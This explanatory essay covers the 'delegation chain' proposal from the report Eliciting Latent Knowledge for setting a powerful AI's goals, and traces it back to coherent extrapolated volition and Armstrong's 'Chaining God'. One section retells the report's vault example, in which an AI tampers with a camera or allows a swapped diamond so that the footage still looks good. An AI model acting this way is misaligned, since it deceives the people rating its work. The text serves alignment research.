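# Judging the far future through a chain of ever wiser delegates

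## What problem is the chain of delegates meant to solve, and where did the idea come from?

A delegation chain is a sequence of people in which each person chooses the next, and the last person's judgement is used to rank outcomes. In an appendix to the long technical report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) proposed using such a chain to set the goals of a powerful artificial intelligence (AI). They worked at the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to align powerful machine-learning systems with what people want.

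A person living today picks a delegate, usually a slightly later version of themselves. That delegate picks another, and so on until a final delegate is wise enough to say which futures are good. An AI predicts these choices and acts now on what it expects the final delegate to favour. The authors offered this as a sketch and did not claim that the definition was precise or that anyone should want to use it as it stands.

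### Outcomes that nobody can yet judge

An AI that chooses between actions by their consequences needs a measure of how good those consequences are. Such a measure is usually called a utility function, and it gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. If an action's consequences last for centuries, the number has to take all of them into account, but the people who would supply it don't know enough to judge that far ahead.

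Christiano and colleagues use the example of an alien form of life. Suppose one action available today leads, in several hundred years, to a world full of these creatures, and another leads to a world without them. Which is better depends partly on whether the creatures matter morally. To answer that, a person would need facts about them that may be impossible to explain to anyone alive now, and concepts that do not exist yet. A complete physical description of the creatures would not help someone who had no settled idea of what would make such an unfamiliar creature's life matter.

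Missing concepts are a much worse problem than missing facts. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) describes a man named Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Fred lacks a single fact. Anyone who wants to help him can see that he "really" wants box B, and he would say so himself once he looked inside. Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what this Fred would want the code of a well-behaved AI to look like. To answer, Fred would need years of education and would have to resolve moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask. It is doubtful whether the Fred of today would recognise the man he would become.

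Yudkowsky measures this gap by "distance", which is roughly how hard it would be to explain an improved person's wish to the person as they are now. At short distance, the person readily agrees once they hear the explanation. At medium distance, they need long education and argument, after which the conclusion seems obvious. At long distance, they find the wish incomprehensible. The question about alien life is probably at long distance, and if so, an AI can't resolve it by explaining the situation and then asking people what they think.

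Christiano and colleagues are content with an AI that covers the basics, by present moral standards, and otherwise waits while people work out what they want. But they think it can't ignore the far future, because other AI systems may seek long-term power at humanity's expense, and an AI that cared only about next week would lose to them. It therefore has to prefer long-run positions in which people still have resources and options, even though nobody can yet say what the resources are for. If no AI could gain influence over the far future, they think an aligned AI could safely stick to near-term concerns.

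### Naming a judge instead of stating a goal

Writing the goal down directly often goes badly in thought experiments. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, developers train an AI to make humans smile, and it ends up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) drew on moral philosophy, psychology and neuroeconomics to argue that human values are complex and hard to specify.

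The alternative, indirect normativity, is to define a goal as whatever some process or judge would conclude, without stating the goal itself. The EA Forum's entry *Indirect normativity* (2022) gives the example of what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, according to Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). The closest idea in moral philosophy is ideal adviser theory, the view that what is good for a person, or what they should value, is whatever an improved version of them would want.

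A will can work in the same way. A father who leaves his money to "whatever cause my daughter thinks best when she is thirty" has given his executor a definite instruction, even though he doesn't know what the cause will be. The instruction has two weaknesses. It depends on the daughter's judgement at thirty and, if the executor has to spend some of the money while she is still twelve, on how well he can guess what she will come to think. Schemes for giving an AI its goals indirectly share both weaknesses, because they need a judge whose judgement can be trusted and an AI that can predict the judge's answer well enough to act on it.

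### Earlier proposals

Yudkowsky's judge was an improved humankind. The coherent extrapolated volition of his title is, roughly, what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had grown up further together. He uses Fred again to illustrate the wish to be a better person. Fred has decided to murder Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. In fact, Fred hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. An extrapolated Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky concludes that helping Fred does not include helping him commit the murder.

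An AI following this scheme would act where the extrapolated wishes of many people agree and few strongly oppose them. Yudkowsky also made it easier for distant, improved selves to forbid than to command. Suppose there is an 80% chance that they would attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can follow. He writes that this may be a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. The 2021 proposal, in its rough form, has no such asymmetry, because the final delegate's liking for an outcome counts equally whether it supports an action or weighs against it.

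The weak part of Yudkowsky's scheme is the extrapolation. He calls the procedure that turns the present Fred into the improved one a "dynamic", but at the crucial point he describes it only as "something complicated". He acknowledged the danger that the label could be applied to a procedure that replaces Fred with a potted plant and reads meaning into the movement of its leaves. The machine also carries out the whole extrapolation by itself, so no real person ever looks at the next, slightly improved Fred and agrees that he is an improvement. A later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, proposes using the scheme with a very advanced AI only if people are extremely confident they can align it on complicated targets.

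Stuart Armstrong proposed crossing a large gap in small steps, with a check at each, in *Chaining God* (Armstrong, 2008). He announced the proposal to a mailing list on 11 March 2008, though the AI Alignment Forum dates the underlying paper to 2007. Armstrong thought that neither a single wish nor the more elaborate extrapolated volition would be enough to make an AI friendly. He wanted humans to guide a machine far more intelligent than themselves, which he granted sounds ridiculous, so he proposed a series of gradually lesser intelligences leading from that machine down to people. According to the summary on LessWrong, a discussion site, humans understand and trust the least advanced AI, that AI verifies the trustworthiness of the next, and so on upwards. In the abstract of an Oxford seminar, Armstrong said this reduces the hard problem of friendliness to the somewhat easier problem of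 trust.

This resembles the delegation chain, which also turns a question about what is good into a series of questions about whom to trust. But the links in Armstrong's chain are machines that exist at the same time and vouch for one another's honesty, while moral judgement stays with the humans at the bottom. The top machine works out what a given moral system would lead to, and people say whether they find the result acceptable. Armstrong justified this division by arguing that people are hopeless at predicting the consequences of certain decisions but good at judging whether those consequences are sound.

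Christiano and colleagues deny the second half of that claim for outcomes like the alien world. If today's humans cannot tell a good far future from a bad one when it is described to them, an honest chain of machines would give them an accurate description they cannot use. In the 2021 proposal, the links are therefore mostly people at successive times, and they delegate moral judgement along the chain as well.

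Armstrong acknowledged that his version has drawbacks. An AI in the chain can only be as advanced as its predecessor can understand, so development is slow. He also thought the method unlikely to bring about anything near the best possible future, because the machines would learn only from present human values. He called the procedure political because the result depends on what people decide along the way and how they decide it. The delegation chain removes the limit to present values by letting the people change, but it still depends on decisions along the way, if anything more heavily, because more people make them.

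### The 2012 formalization, and why Christiano gave it up

Christiano's first attempt, in 2012, addressed the vagueness of the extrapolation by trying to define utility so exactly that the definition could in principle be written as a computer program. The definition starts with a mathematical model of a particular human brain and places the modelled person in a simulated environment, with powerful resources and an enormous amount of time to reflect. The person then outputs a utility, and the AI's goal is to make that number high. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post critical of the idea, compares the definition to "the number of primes less than 2^(2^100)", which is easy to write down and very hard to compute, but still perfectly definite. Nobody has to run the program, and the hope is that an AI could estimate its output without computing it.

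Christiano's definition was attractive partly because it leaves the work of deciding what is good to someone with more time. Philosophers have not settled that question, and people who fear a catastrophe from AI do not want to wait until they do. Christiano claimed that, to his knowledge, his was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if a machine pursued it without restrictions. He did not present it as an adequate solution to the problem of controlling an AI.

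When Christiano replaced this version in 2021, he gave two main reasons, which correspond to the two weak points of the father's will. The one he considered basic is that an AI might be unable to work out the verdict. To use the 2012 definition, a machine has to reason about the output of an abstract computation that will never finish. It has to recognise that the computation describes a human being thinking, and then use what it observes of real people to guess where the thinking would lead. In 2012 Christiano hoped that any AI as clever as a person could do this, perhaps by watching people or asking them, but he already had doubts, and a critic pressed the point at the time. A machine might be very good at acquiring money, energy and influence but too bad at this kind of inference to work out what to use them for.

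His other reason, which he thought more minor, is that a mind alone in a simulated room for a subjective eternity is very unlike any person who has ever lived. It might reach bad conclusions, or just different ones from those real people would reach living real lives.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* illustrates this worry by asking whether the modelled person should get hungry. Hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly, which is a reason to leave hunger out, but the capacity to suffer from hunger seems to be part of the basis for human sympathy. Whoever builds the model therefore has to make a moral choice that looks like a technical one. The same is true of deciding whether the simulated reflection should last a hundred years or ten thousand. The post points out that people have at least thought about right and wrong for thousands of years, whereas nobody has useful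 intuitions about how long to run a simulated philosopher.

The 2021 version addresses much of this. Its judges are people the AI expects to live in the actual world, protected by their own AI, and they get hungry as people ordinarily do, so nobody has to decide that they should. Christiano wanted them to be as similar as possible to the people who will actually exist, partly because very strange humans might behave strangely and partly because an AI would find such humans hard to reason about. The question may still go to simulated philosophers, but only if a delegate trusts them and decides to hand it over. The 2021 version does not solve the problem of duration, since it calls for running the process for a long time without specifying how long.

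Christiano set out to build the new definition entirely from questions that should be easy for an AI to answer. Some require only simple predictions about people. The others require predictions about the future that any AI would need to make in order to seek power, so an AI competent enough to be dangerous would also be competent enough to answer them. The 2012 definition was, at least on paper, a finished piece of mathematics. The new one is less precise because it depends on getting truthful answers from an AI, and in 2021 nobody had a reliable method for doing that.

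### What the machine can be asked

*Eliciting latent knowledge* is mainly about the search for such a method. It describes a hypothetical AI that operates a vault to protect a diamond. A predictive model inside the AI forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, people rate the forecast footage, and the AI carries out the actions that lead to footage people like. Some of those actions might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond, and the footage would look just as good. But a model that correctly predicts what a doctored camera will show must in some sense contain the information that the camera was doctored, and the paper seeks a way to make the model report it. Latent knowledge is information of this kind, which the model uses for its predictions but which does not appear on screen.

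The obvious way to train the model is to ask it questions in easy cases, where people can check the answers, but it may not stay truthful in hard ones. It could instead learn to give the answer a human would believe after watching the footage. Training on easy cases can't rule this out, because the human is right in those cases and an honest model would give the same answers. In hard cases, the model would repeat the human's mistake. The paper examines a series of remedies and describes a possible failure in each, though it expresses hope of progress.

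They limited themselves from the start to narrow elicitation, which means getting truthful answers only to questions that a human already understands and that have an unambiguous answer for anyone who knows what is going on. "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" is such a question. If an AI assembled a strawberry on a plate, atom by atom, the question "Is it really a strawberry?" would fall outside the limits, because no hidden fact settles which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry. They therefore do not require a correct answer to it.

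Narrow elicitation can still help a surprising amount with the strawberry. People can ask where it came from, and insist on one that grew on a plant, which grew from a seed, which came from an earlier plant, and so on back to plants that existed before the AI did anything unusual. Each of those questions has a clear answer. Similarly, someone who wonders whether the cheerful person on camera tomorrow is the one they know today can ask whether that person has gone on living or been replaced by a lookalike.

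Narrow elicitation cannot answer "How good are the consequences of this action?" or the question about alien life, because the person asking lacks the necessary concepts and the method does not supply new ones. This was awkward for Christiano and colleagues. They thought it sensible to start with the narrow problem anyway because it was easier, but they suspected that the techniques they were exploring could never handle anything more ambitious. If narrow answers were not enough to steer a powerful AI, their research would be at best a stepping stone, and they might have to reject solutions to the narrow problem that failed at the wider one. They needed at least one plausible account of how an AI could pursue good long-term outcomes when the only help people had from it was true answers to plain questions.

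The delegation chain is that account. A person today can say whether they would be content to become a certain version of themselves tomorrow, even though they cannot say whether the world of the year 2500 is a good one. To judge tomorrow's version, they need to know such things as whether that person has eaten and whether anyone has shot them, and these questions are within the limits. On this proposal, borderline cases should matter little, because if it is ever unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong.

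That argument looks weak when applied directly to the distant future, because people in 2500 might be thriving in ways that would leave someone from 2021 unsure whether to call them "healthy". It is stronger for a single day, because an ordinary life changes very little in that time, and no one in the chain has to look much further ahead than that.

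## How does the chain work, step by step?

The AI predicts the whole chain before it acts, so nobody has to wait until the year 2500 to hear from the final delegate. Most of the people in the chain may never exist.

Christiano and colleagues first describe the chain for a simple universe without chance. They also assume the AI serves one person, though they think the account would work almost unchanged for a firm, a group of friends or a neighbourhood.

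### From today's person to the final delegate

The AI starts with a set of possible worlds, each of which follows from something it could do. A chess program does something similar when it considers a move, the possible replies, and its own next move after each reply. The AI may also model later copies of itself facing their own decisions, so its possible worlds form a branching tree. No real machine could spell out every branch, so the AI is expected to use rules of thumb to predict features of worlds it has not worked out in detail.

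Most of these worlds contain people whom today's person could choose as a delegate, and many of these candidates are later versions of that person. The AI can predict how the candidates would look on camera and how they would answer questions. But today's person also needs to know that the candidates are what they seem, and not doubles or actors, and must rely for this on the truthful answers that narrow elicitation is supposed to provide.

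Using these answers, today's person picks the candidate whose decisions they most trust, called H1. H1 then picks H2 from the same set of worlds, also by asking the AI questions. Because H1 lives in the future, nobody can ask them, so the AI has to predict what they would say. It does the same for H2, H3 and so on for a long time. Finally, it predicts how much the last delegate would like the result of each action available today, and takes the action whose result that delegate would like most.

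The procedure is a recursion, which means that it applies one rule over and over, each time to the result of the last application. It needs these symbols:

- A is the set of actions the AI could take today, and w(a) is the world that follows from action a.
- P is the set of all possible delegates in all the worlds the AI is considering.
- H₀ is today's person, and Hₙ is the nth delegate after them.
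- S(h, p) is a score for how much person h would trust candidate p with the next decision, after questioning the AI about p.
- V(h, w) is a score for how much person h likes world w.
- k is the number of links in the chain, so Hₖ is the final delegate.

The rule for choosing delegates is then:

Hₙ₊₁ = the p in P with the highest S(Hₙ, p), for n = 0, 1, 2, …, k − 1

The final delegate's liking gives each action its utility, U(a), and the AI takes the action for which U(a) is highest:

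U(a) = V(Hₖ, w(a))

Today's person affects the result only by choosing the first delegate, through S(H₀, p). Their own opinion of the far future, V(H₀, w), is not used. The set P stays the same at every step, so a delegate may choose someone from a world where the delegate making the choice does not exist. Having people judge worlds they don't live in is called decoupling, and it is meant to stop an AI from raising its score by manipulating the inhabitants.

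The rule doesn't guarantee that the delegates' opinions settle down as the chain gets longer, although the final delegate's name, H_limit, suggests that they do, like the terms of a convergent sequence. If the thousandth delegate and the thousand-and-first would rank today's actions differently, what the AI does depends on where somebody decided to end the chain.

### Why each choice looks only a short way ahead

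Christiano and colleagues illustrate a single choice with a door that an AI can lock. One candidate is the person as they will be tomorrow if the AI locks the door, and the other is the same person if the AI leaves it unlocked. Today's person questions the AI and learns that only the second candidate would have missed a meal, which inclines them to pick the first.

The person makes a local judgement: they look at what happened to each candidate over a day and decide how much they like it. They don't try to calculate what the world will be like in three centuries if one candidate starts the chain instead of the other. They can look at the history of the day as well as its result, so they can object to how a candidate became cheerful and well fed.

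As written, the rule allows today's person to pick someone from the year 2500 straight away, but the steps stay short because a sensible chooser would not trust their own opinion of such a distant stranger. Christiano later described the idea in terms of years. Someone watching a person in 2030 might be unable to tell whether that person's life was going well, so they would leave that judgement to someone in 2029. They would rely on the person in 2029 because someone in 2028 had already judged that things were going well in 2029.

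A chooser need not rely on common sense alone. Ideally, machines would help them notice what matters, perhaps through a debate between two powerful AI systems about which candidate deserves more trust. One might point out that a candidate has started to avoid old friends, and the other might reply that the friends had been cheating him. Each side would ultimately have to support its predictions with answers elicited from the AI. The person would still make the choice, but could consider far more than meals and locked doors.

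The usual delegate is a near-future version of oneself, because people tend to trust those who are very like them. But a person can choose someone else, for example when about to die or when someone else is likely to make wiser decisions. A person can also delegate to a machine.

Christiano and colleagues remark that most of the time they might prefer to think for longer before handing over, even if they suspected that another person would prove wiser in the end. Waiting can be better because each delegate chooses the next. If Anna names her friend as H1, the friend chooses H2, and Anna has no further say. If she names tomorrow's Anna instead, tomorrow's Anna can still name the friend, after another day's thought. She loses little by waiting unless tomorrow's Anna is likely to be a worse judge than she is today, for example because she is falling ill.

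### A chain with invented numbers

Suppose an AI has to decide tonight whether to launch a probe that would leave a distant planet full of unfamiliar living creatures in three hundred years. Without the probe, the planet will stay empty. The AI works for a woman named Ruth, who would rather leave the planet alone. She rates the empty planet 7 out of 10 and the inhabited one 3, though she admits she has no idea what the creatures' lives would be like.

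The AI does not act on those ratings. It looks instead for the version of tomorrow's Ruth that she would most trust, and finds three candidates:

- The AI locks the door, and Ruth sleeps well and eats breakfast. She gives this candidate 8.
- The AI locks the door, but Ruth sits up until four in the morning arguing with strangers online. She gives this one 6.
- The AI leaves the door unlocked, a thief empties the kitchen, and Ruth misses a meal. She gives this one 3.

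The same three Ruths are possible tomorrow whether or not the AI launches the probe. The AI therefore can't tell directly from Ruth's scores which action is better, and has to follow the chain further.

| Who chooses | Candidates and their scores | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth today (H0) | Rested and fed: 8. Awake until four: 6. Missed a meal: 3. | The rested Ruth (H1) |
| The rested Ruth (H1) | Ruth in a year, after studying animal minds: 7. Ruth in a year, without the study: 5. | The Ruth who studied (H2) |
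| The Ruth who studied (H2) | Her teacher Ines, after twenty more years of work on which creatures can suffer: 9. Ruth herself, twenty years older: 6. | Ines (H3, the final delegate) |

The last two steps are much longer than a cautious chooser would accept. Covering the same period in one-day steps would take more than seven thousand steps, but the rule at each step would be the same.

The AI now predicts what Ines would think of the two possible planets. The other people's opinions appear here for comparison:

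| | Ruth today | H1 | H2 | Ines (H3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch: planet full of creatures | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Do not launch: empty planet | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |

The calculation uses only the last column. U(launch) is 9 and U(do not launch) is 4, so the AI launches the probe. Ruth would not have launched it, and nobody has persuaded her otherwise. She has only said that she trusts a rested version of herself, who trusts a better-informed version, who trusts Ines.

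The scores in different rows of the first table do not have to be on the same scale. If Ruth scored her candidates out of 100 and H2 scored theirs out of 5, the chain would run through the same people as long as each kept their candidates in the same order.

A change in that order can change the AI's decision. Suppose Ruth admired people who stay up to defend their opinions, and gave the sleepless candidate a 9. That version of Ruth would become H1. Suppose also that she would soon join the strangers she had argued with, and that her chain would end with a man who rates the empty planet at 8 and the inhabited one at 2. The AI would then keep the probe on the ground, even though everyone's view of the planet is the same as before and only Ruth's opinion of staying up to argue has changed.

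### Chance, and what to do when delegates disagree

Christiano and colleagues offered only a sketch, which was not fully precise and might not be desirable. They hoped to return to the subject in much more detail. The simple version does not account for chance, for example.

In the real world, an action rarely settles who tomorrow's person will be, but it makes some versions more likely than others. The chooser therefore has to pick a probability distribution, a list of possible delegates with the chance of each. Suppose locking the door gives Ruth a 90% chance of becoming the rested Ruth, whom she scores at 8, and a 10% chance of becoming the hungry Ruth, whom she scores at 3, because a neighbour bringing supper cannot get in. The average score, weighted by the chances, is 7.5. If leaving the door unlocked makes the two equally likely, its average is 5.5, so Ruth prefers to lock it. The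 authors hope that if the AI is clever enough to keep her safe, the best distribution it can offer her will be fairly good.

The next step is harder, because H1 is now a collection of possible people, each with their own opinion about who should come next. The authors propose to choose the next distribution by its expected score in the eyes of a random member of the present one. With Dₙ for the distribution at step n, the rule becomes:

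Dₙ₊₁ = the available distribution D with the highest average S(h, p), where h is drawn at random from Dₙ and p from D

"Available" distributions are those the AI is considering and could bring about. The starting distribution, D₀, assigns probability 1 to today's person.

Averaging can produce a delegate whom nobody would have put first. Suppose next year's Ruth is equally likely to have become religious or a convinced materialist. The religious Ruth scores a monk at 10 and a biologist at 0, and the materialist Ruth does the reverse. Both give an old friend 7. The monk and the biologist average 5 each, so the friend wins. If the AI had instead followed each possible Ruth separately and let her choose, the friend would never have entered the chain.

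The scale of the scores now matters as well. If the materialist Ruth marks out of 100, giving the biologist 100, the friend 70 and the monk 0, then the biologist's average rises to 50 and the friend's to only 38.5. The biologist wins because one possible Ruth uses bigger numbers. To average the scores fairly, we need some way to tell whether a point means as much to one person as to another. The same difficulty returns at the end of the chain, when several possible final delegates rate today's actions. Christiano and colleagues think such questions of aggregation are not straightforward but can be resolved, though they do not say how.

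Someone might want many delegates even if a single one were available. One reason the authors mention is "adverse selection", in which the person chosen is unusually likely to choose badly. If Ruth could search a million possible versions of tomorrow's self for the one that impressed her most, she might pick one who impressed her only because of a fault she couldn't see. Spreading the choice over the best thousand would give any such candidate much less influence.

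### Delegates who wish the past had gone differently

A delegate may find that no good successor is available. Suppose the AI spent the money on Tuesday, so by Friday it has no way to get Ruth any food for the night. Every version of Saturday's Ruth who could follow from Friday's has then gone hungry. Friday's Ruth would prefer the AI to have acted differently on Tuesday.

The AI needs to know this because it consults her before Tuesday. Her complaint is a reason to keep some money back. The authors think it is important to use such information, because people want an AI to act now in ways that keep them safe later. But the authors also say that using it makes the procedure significantly more complicated.

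In a later online discussion, Christiano described how he would ideally like the AI to do this. Each delegate would say only what they wanted for their own future, much as if they were telling their AI what to do next. If the AI could have provided this better in some other world, it would "back up" and explore that world instead. The delegates would not need to know this would happen, judge their whole situation, or compare it with a very different one.

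Without some way of backing up, people could go far down a bad path before they noticed. An AI might keep them comfortable for centuries while rivals took control of everything outside their homes. People judging only their immediate situation would find nothing wrong, because everyone had eaten and slept. They would discover the failure only when they asked their AI for something large and it lacked the means to do it. Christiano argues that they would never have taken that path if they had understood it earlier, so the AI should treat their later disappointment as a reason to avoid it.

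Christiano doubted that this could work in its strongest form. A delegate who has grown wiser may realise that something in their own past went badly. Reporting it means asking the AI to steer away from the only world in which that delegate exists, so they may prefer to say that all is well. Christiano did not see a clear way to handle this. If the delegate regrets their own earlier thinking, he thought basically any approach would face the same difficulty. He thought the problem was more specific to this proposal when the delegate dislikes something the AI did long ago but keeps quiet to protect their own existence.

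The risk grows if people learn to recognise which possible future is theirs and favour it for that reason. Every group would then praise its own future, no matter how weak its AI had become, and the AI would gain nothing by collecting resources on people's behalf.

### Questions about worlds that never happen

The AI will take only one course of action, so most of the people it consults will never exist, but it still has to predict how they would answer. In the paper, such a question takes this form: how would I reply next week if you took one action now and another later?

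They are not sure that this is reasonable to ask of an AI. They find it plausible only because any system that plans far ahead must consider such cases at least implicitly. The chess program, for example, can't reject a move without some estimate of what would follow. But that estimate may be no more than a number for the strength of a position. An AI might similarly estimate that one plan leaves it richer than another without ever predicting what Ruth would say on the poorer path. Whether it could be made to predict that is a further question.

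### Choosing a successor and a world at the same time

In the simple version, people first spend a long time choosing delegates, and then the last delegate says what the world should be like. Christiano and colleagues say in a note that separating these two stages is artificial. They say every delegate should supply a utility function and help to pick worlds, based on both whom they would hand over to and how much they like what is happening in those worlds. The predictions about both would become more refined as the chain went on.

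The difference matters if something terrible happens along the way. Suppose an action would leave Ruth and all her successors in perfect health but cause a famine on another continent next month. If the AI judges next month's Ruth only as a candidate for delegation, she may look fine. In the fuller version, the AI also considers that Ruth and her early delegates hate the famine, so it can know to prevent the famine without waiting for the final delegate's opinion.

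This leaves open how much the early opinions should count. In the probe example, if the AI adds up all four people's ratings with equal weight, launching gets 3 + 3 + 5 + 9 = 20 and not launching gets 7 + 7 + 5 + 4 = 23, so the AI leaves the planet empty. If each delegate's opinion instead replaces the one before it, Ines still decides and the AI launches. Replacement better fits the note's description of refinement, at least on questions that early delegates do not understand. But Ruth already fully understands the question about the famine, and she might reasonably refuse to let a later delegate overrule her on it. The note gives no formula for telling these two kinds of question apart.

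### What has to be true for the procedure to be reasonable

Christiano and colleagues list four assumptions that they consider critical:

1. It is fairly easy to keep people safe and reasonably happy while the AI carries out complex plans to gain influence and keep options open.
2. People accept a future in which AI systems mostly wait for later humans to work out what is good and meanwhile provide the basics, as present moral views define them. Providing those basics must also be compatible with gaining resources and keeping people safe.
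3. The AI can do basic reasoning about what people want and what future people will say, at least as complex as the reasoning in the authors' own report.
4. The people who take part are basically reasonable and can reason correctly about their situation, at a similar level of complexity.

The assumption that safety requires few resources makes up for a weakness in local judgement. Someone comparing two versions of tomorrow's self can easily see which has eaten better, but not which has an AI in a stronger position against its rivals. If comfort today greatly reduced influence later, delegates who looked only at the coming day would tend to choose comfort at every link and gradually lose control of the future. If safety and comfort take only a small part of the AI's resources, the AI can provide them and still compete for influence.

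Christiano calls the idea behind the first two assumptions "strategy stealing". An AI that works for people could copy any plan a hostile AI might use to gain influence, then hold that influence until people had decided how to use it. Such an AI would rarely settle a matter like Ruth's probe tonight. If it could keep the probe ready for sixty years without giving up much, Ines would probably prefer that to a launch based on a guess about her opinion.

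Waiting is also a moral choice. Someone who believes that present moral views permit an enormous wrong, perhaps in the treatment of animals, may not be content with an AI that provides only the basics as most people now understand them. The paper states that "we are OK" with such a future, and someone who is not has a reason to reject the procedure even if all its predictions are correct.

The requirement to reason well applies to every delegate in the chain. Even if Ruth understands what she is doing when she picks her rested self, H2 might name Ines as a compliment to an old teacher, without realising that Ines will then decide the fate of a planet. The decision would then pass to Ines for a bad reason. In a longer chain, she could still hand it to someone better, if she realises that she should.

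## Can a person pick a wiser delegate without sharing the delegate's wisdom?

At every link in the chain, someone has to choose a person who will understand things the chooser does not. People already do this when they pick a surgeon or a lawyer. They can't follow the expert's reasoning, but they may have good grounds to expect the expert to decide better than they would. Philosophers call this deference, which means adopting another person's judgement because it is theirs, without working out the reasons for it. Philosophers have found fairly exact conditions under which deference makes sense, and a judgement about one day in a candidate's life falls well short of them.

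### Believing today what one expects to believe tomorrow

In "Belief and the Will" (1984), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed the reflection principle, a rule for deferring to one's own later self. Under this principle, people should treat their future selves as experts. In Briggs's rough statement of it in *Distorted Reflection*, a person's present confidence in any claim should equal the confidence they expect to have in it later. If Ruth, whose AI was deciding about the probe, knows that on Friday she will be 60% confident of rain on Saturday, she should be 60% confident today.

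Van Fraassen argued that anyone who breaks the rule will accept bets that together lose money for certain. Maher (1992) says in *Diachronic Rationality* that this argument differs from older ones of its kind because the bets come at different times. Suppose that today Ruth is 40% confident of rain, although she knows she will be 60% confident on Friday. Today she will gladly sell, for 45p, a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. On Friday she will pay 55p to buy the same ticket back, so she loses 10p whether or not it rains.

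People can foresee becoming worse judges, which is a problem for the reflection principle. Maher gives the example of someone who may become sure after ten drinks that they can drive safely. The principle would have them believe, while still sober, that if that happened they would be right. Forgetting causes a similar problem. Ruth is certain today that she had soup for lunch. In a year she will have only a vague idea of what she ate, but that is no reason to doubt it now.

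Monton (2002) discusses a stranger case of forgetting, called Sleeping Beauty. Researchers put a woman to sleep on Sunday, wake her on Monday, and then send her back to sleep with a drug that erases her memory of waking. They toss a fair coin and wake her again on Tuesday only if it lands tails. On Sunday, her confidence in heads is one half. Adam Elga argues that when she wakes on Monday, not knowing which day it is, it should be one third. She could foresee this change on Sunday, so Elga's answer conflicts with the reflection principle, as he points out.

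Van Fraassen (1995) replied to his critics that their examples mostly resembled the story of Ulysses, who knew he would stop thinking straight when he heard the sirens. Such cases are fairly easy to deal with in the delegation chain. The chooser should be able to use narrow elicitation to settle plain questions, such as whether a candidate has had ten drinks or lost their memory, and pick someone else if so.

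A change in standards of evidence is harder to deal with. Suppose a later Ruth is sober and remembers everything, but has come to trust intuition where she used to want experiments. Today's Ruth can learn that this happened without knowing whether it makes her later self a better judge. If she judges the change by her present standards, she will tend to reject any improvement in them.

### When it is better to let someone else decide

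Reflection also fails for some experts with sound judgment. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows that nobody can follow the principle with an expert who might be "modest", meaning less than certain that their own opinions are the ones to defer to. Wise people are often modest in this way, so the principle is of little use for choosing delegates.

Dorst and colleagues replace it with a test based on decisions. A person defers to an expert if, whatever the decision, they would rather give the expert power of attorney than decide for themselves. To state this exactly, let π(w) be the chooser's probability that world w is the real one. An option O has a payoff O(w) in each world. In world w, the delegate picks the option that has the highest expected payoff by the delegate's own probabilities, and S(w) is the payoff that this choice brings. Writing E_π for an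 average weighted by the chooser's probabilities, the condition, called Value, is:

E_π(S) ≥ E_π(O), for every option O in every possible decision

An equivalent condition, Total Trust, concerns opinions alone. Let X be any uncertain quantity, t any number, and E(X) the delegate's estimate of X, whatever it turns out to be:

E_π(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t, for every X and every t

If the chooser learned that the delegate's estimate was at least t, the chooser's own estimate would also be at least t. Dorst and colleagues prove that a chooser who meets either condition also meets the other.

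One of their examples, which has only two possible worlds, fits Ruth's probe. Suppose the creatures would either flourish or suffer, and Ruth thinks each equally likely. Launching the probe is worth +1 to her if they would flourish and −1 if they would suffer, and an empty planet is worth 0. Her delegate is better informed but not certain.

| | Creatures would flourish | Creatures would suffer |
|---|---|---|
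| Ruth's probability | 50% | 50% |
| Delegate's confidence that they would flourish | 90% | 20% |
| Delegate's estimate of launching | +0.8 | −0.6 |
| Delegate's choice | Launch | Do not launch |
| Payoff to Ruth | +1 | 0 |

Ruth expects a value of 0 if she decides for herself, whether or not she launches, and 0.5 if the delegate decides. She can see this without knowing which world is real or how the delegate found out. She also doesn't have to copy the delegate's opinion. If she hears that the delegate is 90% confident that the creatures will flourish, she should become certain of it, because the delegate has that opinion only in the world where they do.

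Ruth does need a reason to think the delegate's opinions follow the truth. Suppose the delegate were 20% confident of flourishing when the creatures would flourish, but 80% confident of flourishing when they would suffer. This delegate would launch only when they would suffer, and Ruth would expect to lose 0.5. According to Dorst and colleagues, a popular repair of the reflection principle would still count Ruth as deferring to this delegate.

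Trusting a delegate on every yes-or-no question is not enough either. Dorst and colleagues found a counterexample with three possible worlds, to which the chooser gives probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%. Whenever the delegate is confident of a claim, the chooser would become at least as confident on learning this. But the two disagree about a gamble that pays 29 in the first world and loses 3 in the second and 13 in the third. The delegate would value it at 6.9, 0.3 or 0.6, depending on which world is real, and so would accept it in all three. The chooser values it at −0.26 and would decline. A decision depends on how much is at stake as well as on what is true, and small differences in confidence can combine to change it. This is a difficulty for a method that starts from plain questions about what happened to a candidate.

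The paper supports the hopeful view that a person can pick a wiser delegate without sharing the delegate's wisdom. It proves that Total Trust is equivalent to expecting the delegate's estimates to be more accurate than one's own on every measure of accuracy in a very broad class. A person can have good evidence of that accuracy without having the knowledge behind it, just as a patient can learn how often a surgeon's operations succeed without knowing how to operate.

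All of this assumes that the delegate tries to maximise the chooser's payoffs. In the example, Ruth gains because a delegate who knows more uses that knowledge to get what Ruth wants. A delegate who wanted something else could use the same knowledge against her.

### Trusting a delegate to choose the next one

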